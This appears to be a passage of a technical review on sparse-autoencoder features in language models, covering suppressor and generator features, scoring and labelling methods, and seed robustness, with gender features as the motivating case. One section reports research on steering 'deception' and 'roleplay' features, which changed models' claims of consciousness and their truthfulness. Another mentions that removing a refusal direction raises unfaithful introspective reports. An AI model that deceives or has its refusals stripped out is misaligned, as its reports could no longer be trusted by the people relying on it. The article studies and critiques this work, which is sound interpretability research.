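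The activations of suppression neurons were less intuitive. A neuron that lowers the probability of years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they work with neurons that raise the probability of years to make the prediction better calibrated.

If SAE features behave the same way, one that suppresses "she" will be most active just before "she". Someone who labels the feature from the texts that activate it will probably call it a "she" feature and expect removing it to make "she" less likely. Late layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku contain suppressors like this. One is typically active just before the word "Austin" and lowers that word's logit. These features may regulate confidence, but their exact role is unknown.

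Gurnee and colleagues described suppression neurons using weights and activations, and intervened only on other kinds of neuron. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports ablations of universal neurons, which have close counterparts in separately trained models. Most of the universal neurons in late layers make groups of tokens more or less likely. Setting universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the other neurons changed them very little. But the study measured these changes only by KL divergence, which doesn't show whether removing a neuron that suppresses years makes years more likely.

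Ablating a different kind of neuron, the entropy neuron, did produce a release. Entropy neurons have almost no direct effect on any particular logit. When Gurnee and colleagues forced one to higher values, this increased the final scale factor, which squeezed all the logits together and made the model less certain. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) removed entropy neurons while giving models repeated statements that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as a prompt that gives "Italy" where the model had learned "France". They conclude from the ablation that the neurons inhibit the use of information from the prompt in favour of stored knowledge.

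Removing an entropy neuron can thus make "Italy" more likely even though the neuron has no specific connection to Italy. The same could happen with gender. If "her" is already the most likely next word, removing a component that keeps probability spread across other words would make "her" even more likely.

### Features for known and unknown names

When a chat model declines to answer a question about a person it has no information on, some part of it must detect that the name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that do this in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

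For each feature they calculated how often it was on at the last token of known and of unknown names:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. To find a general feature, they took the one whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest, excluding any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens. They did the same for known names with the subtraction reversed. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often, as expected.

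Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and adding the known-name direction lowered them slightly. They compared these results with steering by ten random features. They also removed the unknown-name direction by editing the model's weights so that no component could write along it, and refusals fell sharply. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

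The unknown-name feature is therefore a generator for refusals. It may also be a suppressor for factual answers. Certain late attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question, and adding the unknown-name direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for known names. This reduces the information available for an answer.

The interventions are only partly comparable to ablating a single feature. The steering was strong, with a vector about twice as long as the model's normal state at those layers. The weight edit removed more than an ablation would, because it also removed whatever other features contributed along the same direction, at every token. The random features were a control for the steering but not for the weight edit.

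The released answers are also usually inventions rather than hidden knowledge, because Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as unknown only if the model had failed on every fact about it. For example, the model normally declined to give a birth date for a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but it generated the date August 1, 1994 when the known-name direction was added.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default. Features that are on when the model responds as an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, inhibit that group. Changing features in this circuit can make the model answer questions it has no answer to, or decline ones it could answer. The familiar-name features indirectly suppress refusals, so removing them can release refusals, while removing the "can't answer" features can release answers. These features come from a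 cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE.

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* looked for the same pattern in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and found a feature that separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations scored 0.887, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pattern does carry over to the larger model, but finding it doesn't require an SAE. The paper also tested whether steering with such features could make a model's answers better reflect what it knows. As the title indicates, steering induced hallucinations instead.

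Removing a feature that pushes against an output can also have almost no effect. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest a reading that turns out to be wrong. For each of three types of sentence, the study removed the ten features in Gemma 2 2B that most favoured the wrong reading, which was expected to improve accuracy on comprehension questions. When the model was tested on the same type of sentence that the features came from, accuracy stayed at 73.0% and 83.3% for two types and rose from 70.9% to 72.9% for the third. The largest increase, to 79.2%, came from removing features found on a different type. A feature's effect on one measure may therefore be a poor predictor of the model's answers to a related question. This matters when researchers select gender features by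 their effect on a pronoun and then read whole captions.

### Deception features and claims of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) report a release that is large but hard to interpret. They worked with SAE features in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B whose labels mention deception or roleplay, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". They told the model to focus on its own focus and continuously feed its output back into its input. After it responded, they asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly.

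In the main comparison, they steered two to four randomly chosen features from this set at once. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with negative steering (strengths from −0.6 to −0.4) and in 16% with positive steering (0.4 to 0.6). Steering six features one at a time gave the same pattern.

Turning the features down and up had opposite effects, so general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. But a yes-or-no question can't show whether a feature lowers "yes" or raises "no", so competition remains possible. Negative steering, unlike ablation, also has an effect where a feature was already off. If the deception features were mostly inactive in these conversations, the experiment shows what the reversed directions do without showing that the features had been suppressing anything.

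Berg and colleagues favour the reading that the features affect honesty. They argue that if the claims of experience were roleplay, amplifying roleplay features should have produced more of them, but it produced fewer. At face value, this suggests that the model is roleplaying when it denies experience. They also applied the steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, and the difference was in the same direction in 28 of 29 categories. However, both scores come from steered models, so the gap does not show whether turning the features down made the model more truthful or turning them up made it less truthful.

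Berg and colleagues offer two results against a rival explanation, that developers train chat models to deny consciousness and the steering weakens this training. The same steering had little effect on how the model responded to requests for violent, sexual or other content that training discourages, so it does not seem to weaken trained restrictions in general. It also produced no claims of experience after three control prompts: one about Roman history, one about consciousness as a concept, and one with no introduction.

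The control prompts are weaker evidence than they may appear, because removing a suppressor raises an output only if something else in the model promotes it. If the control prompts did not promote claims of experience, or if the trained denial was especially strong on those prompts, partly weakening the denial could still leave the rate at zero. Berg and colleagues say that settling the matter would require base models, which have not had this later training, and that they cannot yet rule out interference with that training.

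*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the trained-denial reading some indirect support. It does not test Berg and colleagues' deception features, but it shows that removing a model's refusal direction, which controls its trained tendency to decline requests, can increase introspective reports in open models. It also warns that methods like this could produce more convincing but unfaithful reports.

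The claims could also be imitation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training text is full of human descriptions of experience, and that one model can play characters who claim consciousness or deny it. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the model might continue human-like text without internally representing it as roleplay. In that case, turning down roleplay features would not remove the imitation.

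*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) tried to measure what models represent as true separately from what they write. It trained classifiers on the models' internal activity and applied them to statements about the models' own sentience. When a system prompt told a model to always answer "yes", its answers changed dramatically, but the classifier still assigned a probability below 0.25 to assertions of sentience and above 0.7 to denials. Results were similar in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Berg and colleagues' model. If the classifiers measure something like belief, this is evidence against the idea that the denials conceal a contrary belief. The study did not repeat the self-referential prompt or the feature steering, so it does not explain the release.

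The experiment shows that these directions strongly influence the model's answer to one question after one kind of prompt. It is unclear whether they suppress claims of experience or promote denials, and neither answer would determine whether the claims are true.

### A French feature and the difference between output and knowledge

The French feature in *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* is a clear example of a generator. With the feature ablated, Gemma 3 stopped producing French but could still understand it, and its results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, remained intact. The paper concludes that the intervention changes what the model tends to write without changing what it knows.

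Experiments on related models support the idea that language features control output. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) ran the converse test in two earlier Gemma models. It selected the features whose activation differed most between English and another language, which are differential features in the sense used here. Changing one of them at a single layer switched the output to that language with a success rate of up to 90%. Selecting by activation can therefore find generators, at least for language.

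*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that removing the top two features for a language made models much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on other languages. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several French features together harmed French more than the separate removals would suggest, with no such extra effect on other languages, so the features seem to work jointly.

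To translate a sentence into French, a model has to work out what the sentence means, choose French as the output language, and find French words for the meaning. If any of these steps fails, the model won't produce correct French, so we can't tell which step failed from the lack of French alone. A model that has lost only the ability to choose French may still have all of its knowledge of the language.

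*Translation Heads* (2026) separated two of these steps in Gemma 3 12B. Removing 1% of the model's attention heads, chosen for their role in selecting the language, made its translations switch between French and other languages. Removing 1% chosen for their role in carrying meaning left the output in French but made it omit or distort parts of the original. These are attention heads, not SAE features, but the result confirms that language choice and content can fail separately.

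To find out whether knowledge survives an ablation, a researcher needs a task that uses the same knowledge but a different output, such as answering questions in English about a French passage. Ending the ablation is not informative, because it only restores the original run. The question is harder to answer for methods that permanently change a model to make it forget something. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) addresses it by testing whether the supposedly forgotten features can be restored inside the changed model.

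Part of the knowledge may also lie outside the SAE. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on an output language, uses the following measure of an SAE's fidelity, written here in the notation of this article:

$$1 - \frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|}{\|x\|}$$

For example, if the SAE error is 30% as long as the model's state, the fidelity is 0.7. Changing a feature does not change the error, so an ablation that keeps the error could remove every French feature and still leave information about French for later layers to use.

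A captioning model that stops writing "woman" after an ablation may still distinguish women from men when matching pictures to descriptions. Some models also encode gender that they do not normally express. A rise in gendered words, however, does not show that the model had already encoded the person's gender. Ferrando and colleagues' interventions produced answers even about people who did not exist.

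### Applying the evidence to SAE features

Researchers can apply the weight test for suppression neurons to SAE features almost unchanged, because neurons and features both add a fixed direction. For a feature in the last few layers, where the direct path matters most, a researcher can calculate $d_i \cdot u_t$ for every token and check whether the most negative values belong to gendered words.

Results about attention heads are harder to transfer to SAE features. L10H7 writes a different vector for each word it suppresses, so an SAE may need many features to describe this head. Ablating any one of them might then release a single word in a few contexts. A search for one powerful suppressor feature could miss such a mechanism even if it is strong.

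Unlike heads and neurons, SAE features also depend on the SAE, and another SAE trained on the same model may divide the same activity differently. If a gender suppressor is a real part of the model's computation, a separately trained SAE should also yield a feature, or a group of features, with the same effect.

The copy-suppression study sets a demanding standard. To meet it for a gender feature, researchers would need to show that the feature has a negative effect on the gendered word itself, trace how that effect reaches the output, and estimate from ordinary text how much of the feature's influence is due to suppression. Ferrando and colleagues' work is a more realistic benchmark for SAE features. They selected features on one set of names and tested them on others, both added and removed the unknown-name direction, compared the effects of steering with those of random features, and traced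 part of the effect to particular attention heads. If a gender study shows only a rise in gendered words after one ablation, its evidence is much weaker.

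## How candidate gender features are found and labelled

An SAE can have a million features, and ablating each one on every prompt would take too long. Researchers therefore score all the features with a faster method, then ablate and label the few that score highest. Most scores and labels depend on when a feature is active, which makes suppressors easy to miss or mislabel.

### Scores based on activation

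The simplest score is the difference between a feature's mean activation on female inputs and on male inputs:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{female}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{male}}$$

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) counts how often a feature is on, not how strongly:

$$C_i = \text{freq}_{\text{task}}(i) - \text{freq}_{\text{neutral}}(i)$$

Here a feature counts as on if it is active anywhere in a prompt. In a gender study, female and male texts would replace the task and neutral prompts. The difference in mean activation and the difference in frequency can rank features differently. Suppose one feature has an activation of 1 on 90% of female texts and 10% of male texts, and another has an activation of 50 on 5% of female texts and is off on all other texts. The second feature has the larger difference in mean activation (2.5 versus 0.8), but the first has the larger difference in frequency (0.8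 versus 0.05).

A difference between two groups can also come from something other than gender, such as the topics of the texts. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compares a target group $A$ with two other groups at once:

$$s_i = \frac{z_i^{AB} + z_i^{AC}}{2}$$

Here $z_i^{AB}$ is feature $i$'s mean activation in $A$ minus its mean activation in $B$, standardised across all the SAE's features. $z_i^{AC}$ is the same measure for $A$ and $C$. For gender, $B$ could be texts about men, and $C$ could be texts that mention no people.

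Correlation with a gender label is closely related to the mean difference. If the label is 1 for female and 0 for male, and a share $q$ of the inputs is female, then

$$r_i = \Delta_i\,\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{\text{sd}(f_i)}$$

The correlation always has the same sign as the mean difference, but it favours features whose activation varies little for other reasons.

A third approach starts from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read gender from the model's state $x$. A linear probe computes $w \cdot x$ for some weight vector $w$. Because $x$ is roughly a sum of feature contributions, $w \cdot x \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$, and Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, score each feature by

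$$c_i = w \cdot d_i$$

This score ignores whether the feature is ever on. It can also depend on arbitrary training choices. Tiwari and colleagues trained probes to detect true statements, using different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but only about four of the 30 features with the largest scores under the heaviest penalty were also in the top 30 for the unpenalised probe. The features a gender probe relies on may therefore not be a well-defined set. Tiwari and colleagues used a different kind of probe for their main experiment.

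How strongly a feature is associated with an input is also a poor guide to how much removing it changes the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied ten SAE features in GPT-2 small that were active when a particular name was the right completion. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, and removing it lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of only 19, but removing it lowered the preference by 1.16 logits. Across the ten features, the correlation between this ratio and the effect of removing the feature was −0.56. With only ten features, this could be chance, but it gives no sign that the most selective features have the largest effects.

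Munigety also reworded the prompts. The features stayed nearly as active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. On eight names missing from the original list, none of the ten features was the most active. Anyone who selects gender features using a fixed list of names or sentence templates could run into both problems.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the features with the top activation statistics is not the best way to steer. Features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tended to steer about equally well, so keeping only the top few can leave out parts of a concept that the SAE has split across several features.

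### Scores based on effects

An attribution score estimates what ablation does to a chosen output. Averaged over $n$ prompts, and with the order of subtraction that makes a release positive, it is

$$a_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} f_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m\big)$$

The researcher has to specify the output $m$ in advance. An output score instead measures how strongly a feature promotes the tokens its decoder direction points to.

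Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, define one such score. They first calculate $d_i \cdot u_t$ for every token, after a rescaling step, a method known as the logit lens. The 20 tokens with the highest values form a list $\ell$. The input score is the share of the tokens $T$ that most activate the feature that also appear in this list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

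For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a large increase in the feature, and compare

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\Big)\,p(\ell^*)$$

where $\ell^*$ is the token from the list that ranks highest in the model's prediction, $r$ is its rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A score near 1 means that steering makes one of the listed tokens almost certain.

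Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. One early feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word were "primary".

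Arad and colleagues also used the output score to choose features for AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. When they discarded features with output scores below 0.1, SAEs scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, two to three times what the benchmark's creators had reported for SAEs. Selection accounts for only part of that gain, because SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it in the same study. Compared with those results, selection raised the score by 86% at the first layer and 21% at the second.

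This score is badly suited to finding suppressors. If a feature mainly lowers "she", then "she" is at the bottom of the logit-lens ranking, not among the top 20 tokens. Those 20 will be whatever tokens the feature happens to promote slightly, so the feature will probably get a low output score and be filtered out. The neutral prompt is also a problem, because "she" is already unlikely after "In my experience," and its probability cannot fall much. A version for suppressors would take the 20 tokens with the lowest logits, use a prompt such as "The nurse said that", and check whether those logits drop. It would still miss features that act mainly through later layers.

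*Look Before You Steer* avoids the fixed list by measuring how much steering changes the whole distribution of next words:

$$\delta_i = \sum_t \big|p_{\text{steered}}(t) - p_{\text{base}}(t)\big|$$

The method discards features with an average score below 0.01. This keeps suppressors but loses the direction of the effect. A feature scores 0.2 whether it moves 10 percentage points of probability from "he" to "she" or from "she" to "he".

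### Keeping the sign

Many studies rank features by the absolute value of a score, which is sensible for finding features that matter but mixes opposite roles. Suppose four features have these attribution scores for the logit of "she", relative to unrelated words:

| Feature | More active on | Predicted change in "she" after ablation | Rank by absolute value | Candidate role for "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
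| A | Women | −0.9 | 1 | Generator |
| B | Women | +0.7 | 2 | Suppressor |
| C | Men | +0.5 | 3 | Suppressor |
| D | Men | −0.2 | 4 | Generator |

To a first approximation, ablating features A, B, C and D together raises "she" by only 0.1, so a researcher might conclude that none of them matters. But ablating only B and C raises it by 1.2, and ablating only A and D lowers it by 1.1. Researchers can avoid this mistake by making two lists, one from each end of the signed ranking, and ablating them separately.

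The sign of a feature's activation difference doesn't show the sign of its effect. A and B would both appear in a list of features that are more active on women. The sign of a probe weight shows only whether the feature makes the probe's answer more female.

Averaging over prompts can also hide the sign of a feature's effect. If a feature raises "she" by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the others, its average signed score is zero. Averaging absolute values instead gives 0.5, which shows that the feature has an effect but not that the effect runs in both directions. Reporting the share of prompts with each sign, separately for male and female inputs, shows both.

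### When activation scores leave the effect open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain mathematically why activity and effect come apart. Let $\Gamma_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x m$ be the model's sensitivity to feature $i$, meaning how fast the output rises when the feature increases. For a single token position, the average first-order effect of ablation is

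$$-\mathbb{E}[f_i\,\Gamma_i] = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]\;\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_i]}_{\text{product of means}} \;\underbrace{-\;\text{cov}(f_i, \Gamma_i)}_{\text{covariance}}$$

The terms add across positions. The covariance can be positive or negative, and it can be larger than the product of means when a feature is rarely active.

In a hypothetical set of ten prompts, a feature is active on only one. Its activation there is 10 and the model's sensitivity is −0.5, while the sensitivity on the other nine prompts is 0.1. The mean activation is 1 and the mean sensitivity is 0.04, so the product of means predicts that ablation will lower "she" by 0.04. But ablation raises "she" by 5 on the prompt where the feature is active and changes nothing on the others, for an average increase of 0.5. The covariance term accounts for the 0.54 difference. Labelling features by the product of means would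 therefore misclassify this suppressor as a weak generator.

Guo and colleagues also prove a more general limit on scores calculated from activations and outputs alone, such as mean differences, correlations and probe weights. No such score can determine the size or even the sign of an ablation's effect whenever the average change the ablation makes to the model's state is not a combination of differences between observed states. Running a model on texts shows only how its output varies across the states those texts produce, and an ablation can move the state in a direction in which those states never differ. Two models could then agree on every observed text and still respond to the ablation in opposite ways.

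One of their examples is easy to adapt to gender. Suppose features A and B always have the same activation, and only B affects "she". A then predicts "she" perfectly, but removing A has no effect on "she". More texts of the same kind would not help distinguish the two features, because A and B would have the same activation in those texts too.

The proof assumes that the researcher knows only the observed texts and outputs, and that the model has some general smoothness. A researcher with access to the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which largely removes the problem. The proof therefore establishes a limit on what activation data can show, but it does not establish that the effects of such features are unknowable.

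Guo and colleagues tested SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. FDFI, a statistical method for finding important features, selected 39 features for this task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. That feature had been selected for its association with the answer, but it was suppressing the answer, or at least promoting a rival. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it does not show how common such cases are.

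Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A probe did so in only 17–35%, which is worse than guessing, mainly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that was off there, even if it was active earlier in the sentence. The low figure shows that the probe often predicted zero, not that it usually predicted the opposite sign. A gender probe that reads only the token before the pronoun would likewise predict no change for a feature that is active on "nurse" but off at that token.

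The gradient's sign was still right for nearly all features when the researchers steered by up to a feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that strength its estimates were far off for most features.

Guo and colleagues also used each method to choose a set of up to ten features per task, then ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation or probe weights in every combination of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by mean difference in most combinations. The comparison used absolute effects, so it did not test whether attribution can distinguish suppressors from generators. None of the tasks involved gender, but Shan and Mueller compare attribution with correlation on gender bias.

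### Features a probe reads and features a model uses

Tiwari and colleagues tested the same gap by ablating whole sets of features. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual statements incorrectly and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". Their probe read from the model's middle layers whether a statement was in fact true. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, and again by the model's average sensitivity:

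$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|\,\right], \qquad M = \text{logit}(\text{True}) - \text{logit}(\text{False})$$

The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, though chance would give 0.02 and 2.44. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated three equal-sized sets of features: those high in both rankings ("shared"), those high only in the probe's ranking ("probe-only"), and random ones. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Every answer remained a valid "True" or "False".

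Choosing features on one half of the statements and testing them on the other produced a smaller gap between shared and probe-only features than in the main result. Shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so probe-only features do have some effect.

A further comparison, averaged over five runs with 16 features in each set, included two more methods:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
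|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the sensitivity ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The poor result for the sensitivity ranking is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that gradients are reliable, because $A_i$ omits two things they kept: the activation $f_i$ and the sign, which the absolute value removes. Without the activation, a feature can rank high even if it is never on. The best set in the table came from the probe and also took activation into account, so the problem lies less in probes than in ignoring how active each feature is.

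The random control is weak here because removing the random sets barely changed the model's predictions. The shared set is a better control for the probe features, because removing the top 16 probe features shortened the state by more than twice as much as removing 16 shared features, but still flipped fewer answers.

Removing 16 of the shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so as a group they were mainly generators of "True". Answers did not become more accurate. Removing more shared features raised the share of flipped answers to 31% at 96 features, but the share then fell to 10% at 126. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the fall to the last features pushing in the opposite direction from the earlier ones. This is the cancellation in the example of features A to D, and it arose because both rankings had discarded the sign.

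### Labels from the most activating inputs

To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts or images on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what these examples have in common. The resulting label describes when the feature is active. Features A and B in the table above are both active on women, so both could be labelled "female", even though one raises "she" and the other lowers it.

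Arad and colleagues cite earlier work in which the quality of such explanations correlated weakly and negatively with features' causal role. They conclude that a feature's activations do little to predict whether it steers well. A more informative label for B would have two parts, such as "active on text about women; lowers 'she' and 'her'". The second part requires measuring which logits fall as well as which rise.

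### Labels at different steering strengths

Researchers often check a label by steering the feature at one strength and reading the text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* argues that one strength is not enough and proposes testing several strengths with each of three kinds of intervention: one feature, several features together, and random directions that disturb the model equally.

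One feature in the small Qwen model had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because the texts that most activated it contained phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". (A blind repeat of the labelling gave two further labels.) If the label described its effect, amplifying the feature should produce more disclaimers and steering against it should produce fewer. The table shows what happened, together with a feature that behaved as expected:

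| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI self-disclaimer": answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| "Humans creating art": answers with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

Disclaimers became rarer at both −500 and +500, so the feature would look like a generator of disclaimers if tested only at −500 and a suppressor if tested only at +500. At +500 the model often wrote in a contemplative voice instead, with lines about pondering the nature of thought.

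Part of this pattern comes from damage to the answers. At −1000, a standard test for very short or repetitive text flagged 10.4% of answers as broken. At +1000 it flagged only 2.1%, but answers in the contemplative voice had begun to repeat their own phrases. Even at +500, where the test flagged no answers, word variety was less than half its normal level and only 12 of 96 answers were free of substantial repetition. A third feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", seemed to lose its effect at +1000, but 88.9% of those answers were loops or nonsense.

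A feature in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. Its label also mentioned AI disclaimers, and steering it at −200 reduced them from 97.2% to 61.1%. The steering also raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, an effect the label did not indicate. Word variety stayed at 98% of normal at −200 but fell to 36% at −400 and 51% at +400, so here too both extremes damaged the text.

These cases may be unusual. A screen of all 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent change of this kind, although according to the paper, Qwen's text was already degraded at the strengths where its style changed. The experiments also added directions rather than ablating them. For a supposed suppressor of "she", the useful part of the curve is at strengths close to zero, before the text degrades.

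The grid also shows that testing one feature at a time can miss the effects of combining features. At −500, steering against any one of three Qwen features left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but steering against all three at once produced text with normal sentence structure and meaningless codes in place of content in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that disturbed the model equally did this in 6 of 2,400 answers. The random directions still reduced the variety of words to 65% of normal, so they are useful for comparing the kind of damage but are not a harmless baseline.

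### Labels for image features

Labelling image features poses an additional problem because a photograph contains many things at once. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of labelling features in the image-processing parts of two vision-language models (VLMs), Gemma 3 and InternVL3. The usual method is to show the VLM the five images that most activate a feature, with a highlight or mask marking where the feature is active, and ask what the images share. The alternative is to give the VLM a plain white image, add the feature's decoder direction at every position, and ask what it sees.

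A label was tested by generating new images from it and checking whether they activated the feature more than random photographs did. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 3, labels from steering scored 0.675, and labels from the most activating images, shown with highlights, scored 0.791. Combining the two methods, by adding the feature's direction while the VLM looks at the activating images, raised the score to 0.838. Results for InternVL3 were similar.

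However, steering avoided the error of giving background features labels about animals. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most. With highlights, the usual method made this error for 125 of them. For example, it labelled a feature that responded to branches "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Masks that hid the rest of the image reduced the errors to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3, and steering produced none. The error rate among all features is probably lower, because the researchers chose features on which the methods disagreed. The combined method scored better but still made most of these errors with highlights (116 and 117).

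The same mistake could easily occur with gender features. If most of the images that activate a kitchen feature show women cooking, the feature may be labelled "woman". Ablating it would then test how the kitchen feature affects captions, and a change in gendered words could reflect the model's stereotypes about who cooks.

Steering on a white image gives causal evidence about what a feature adds to a description, but it is a poor way to find suppressors. The model would not normally write "woman" about a white image, so steering cannot reveal that a feature suppresses the word, and the label will describe whatever else the feature does. The tests of label quality do not help because they measure which images activate a feature, not which words it makes less likely. Labelling a possible suppressor would require steering on images of women and recording which words disappear.

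### The same ablation in another SAE

A feature with a convincing score and label could still be an accident of how one SAE was trained. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its closest counterpart in an SAE trained from different random starting numbers (another seed).

The experiments used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs and matched the features of each pair so that their decoder directions agreed as closely as possible overall. If removing a feature changes the encoder's output by $\delta$, and removing its match changes it by $\delta'$, the output error is

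$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

with both sums taken over the same 500 images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be at most half as large as the first change. A match with an effect in exactly the same direction but half the size would just pass.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
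|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

Almost no control pair passed. Li matched features to SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Shuffling the matches between trained SAEs also produced no passes among 4,608 pairs. The passes among non-control pairs are therefore not due to a lenient criterion. The settings differ in several ways, so it is unclear from these results why the pass rates vary so much.

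At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder directions were both close, because two features can add the same direction to different parts of an image. Feature splitting does not explain most of the failures either. When Li tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE, the number of passes rose only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852.

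These results come from image encoders, which do not generate text, and Li did not study gender. If language models behave similarly, a gender suppressor found in one SAE may well have no single counterpart in another. Its measured effect would still be real, since ablating it did change the model, but the lack of a counterpart would be a reason not to describe the feature as a unit of the model's own computation.

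A pass would not settle whether a suppressor carries over either, because the criterion covers the whole output. Suppose gender accounts for 1% of the squared size of the change. A match that reproduced everything else but had the opposite effect on gender would have an output error of 0.04 and would pass easily. To show that a suppressor carries over, a study would have to compare the two ablations on a gender measure, such as the change in the logit of "she".

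## Removing gender features and reading the generated text

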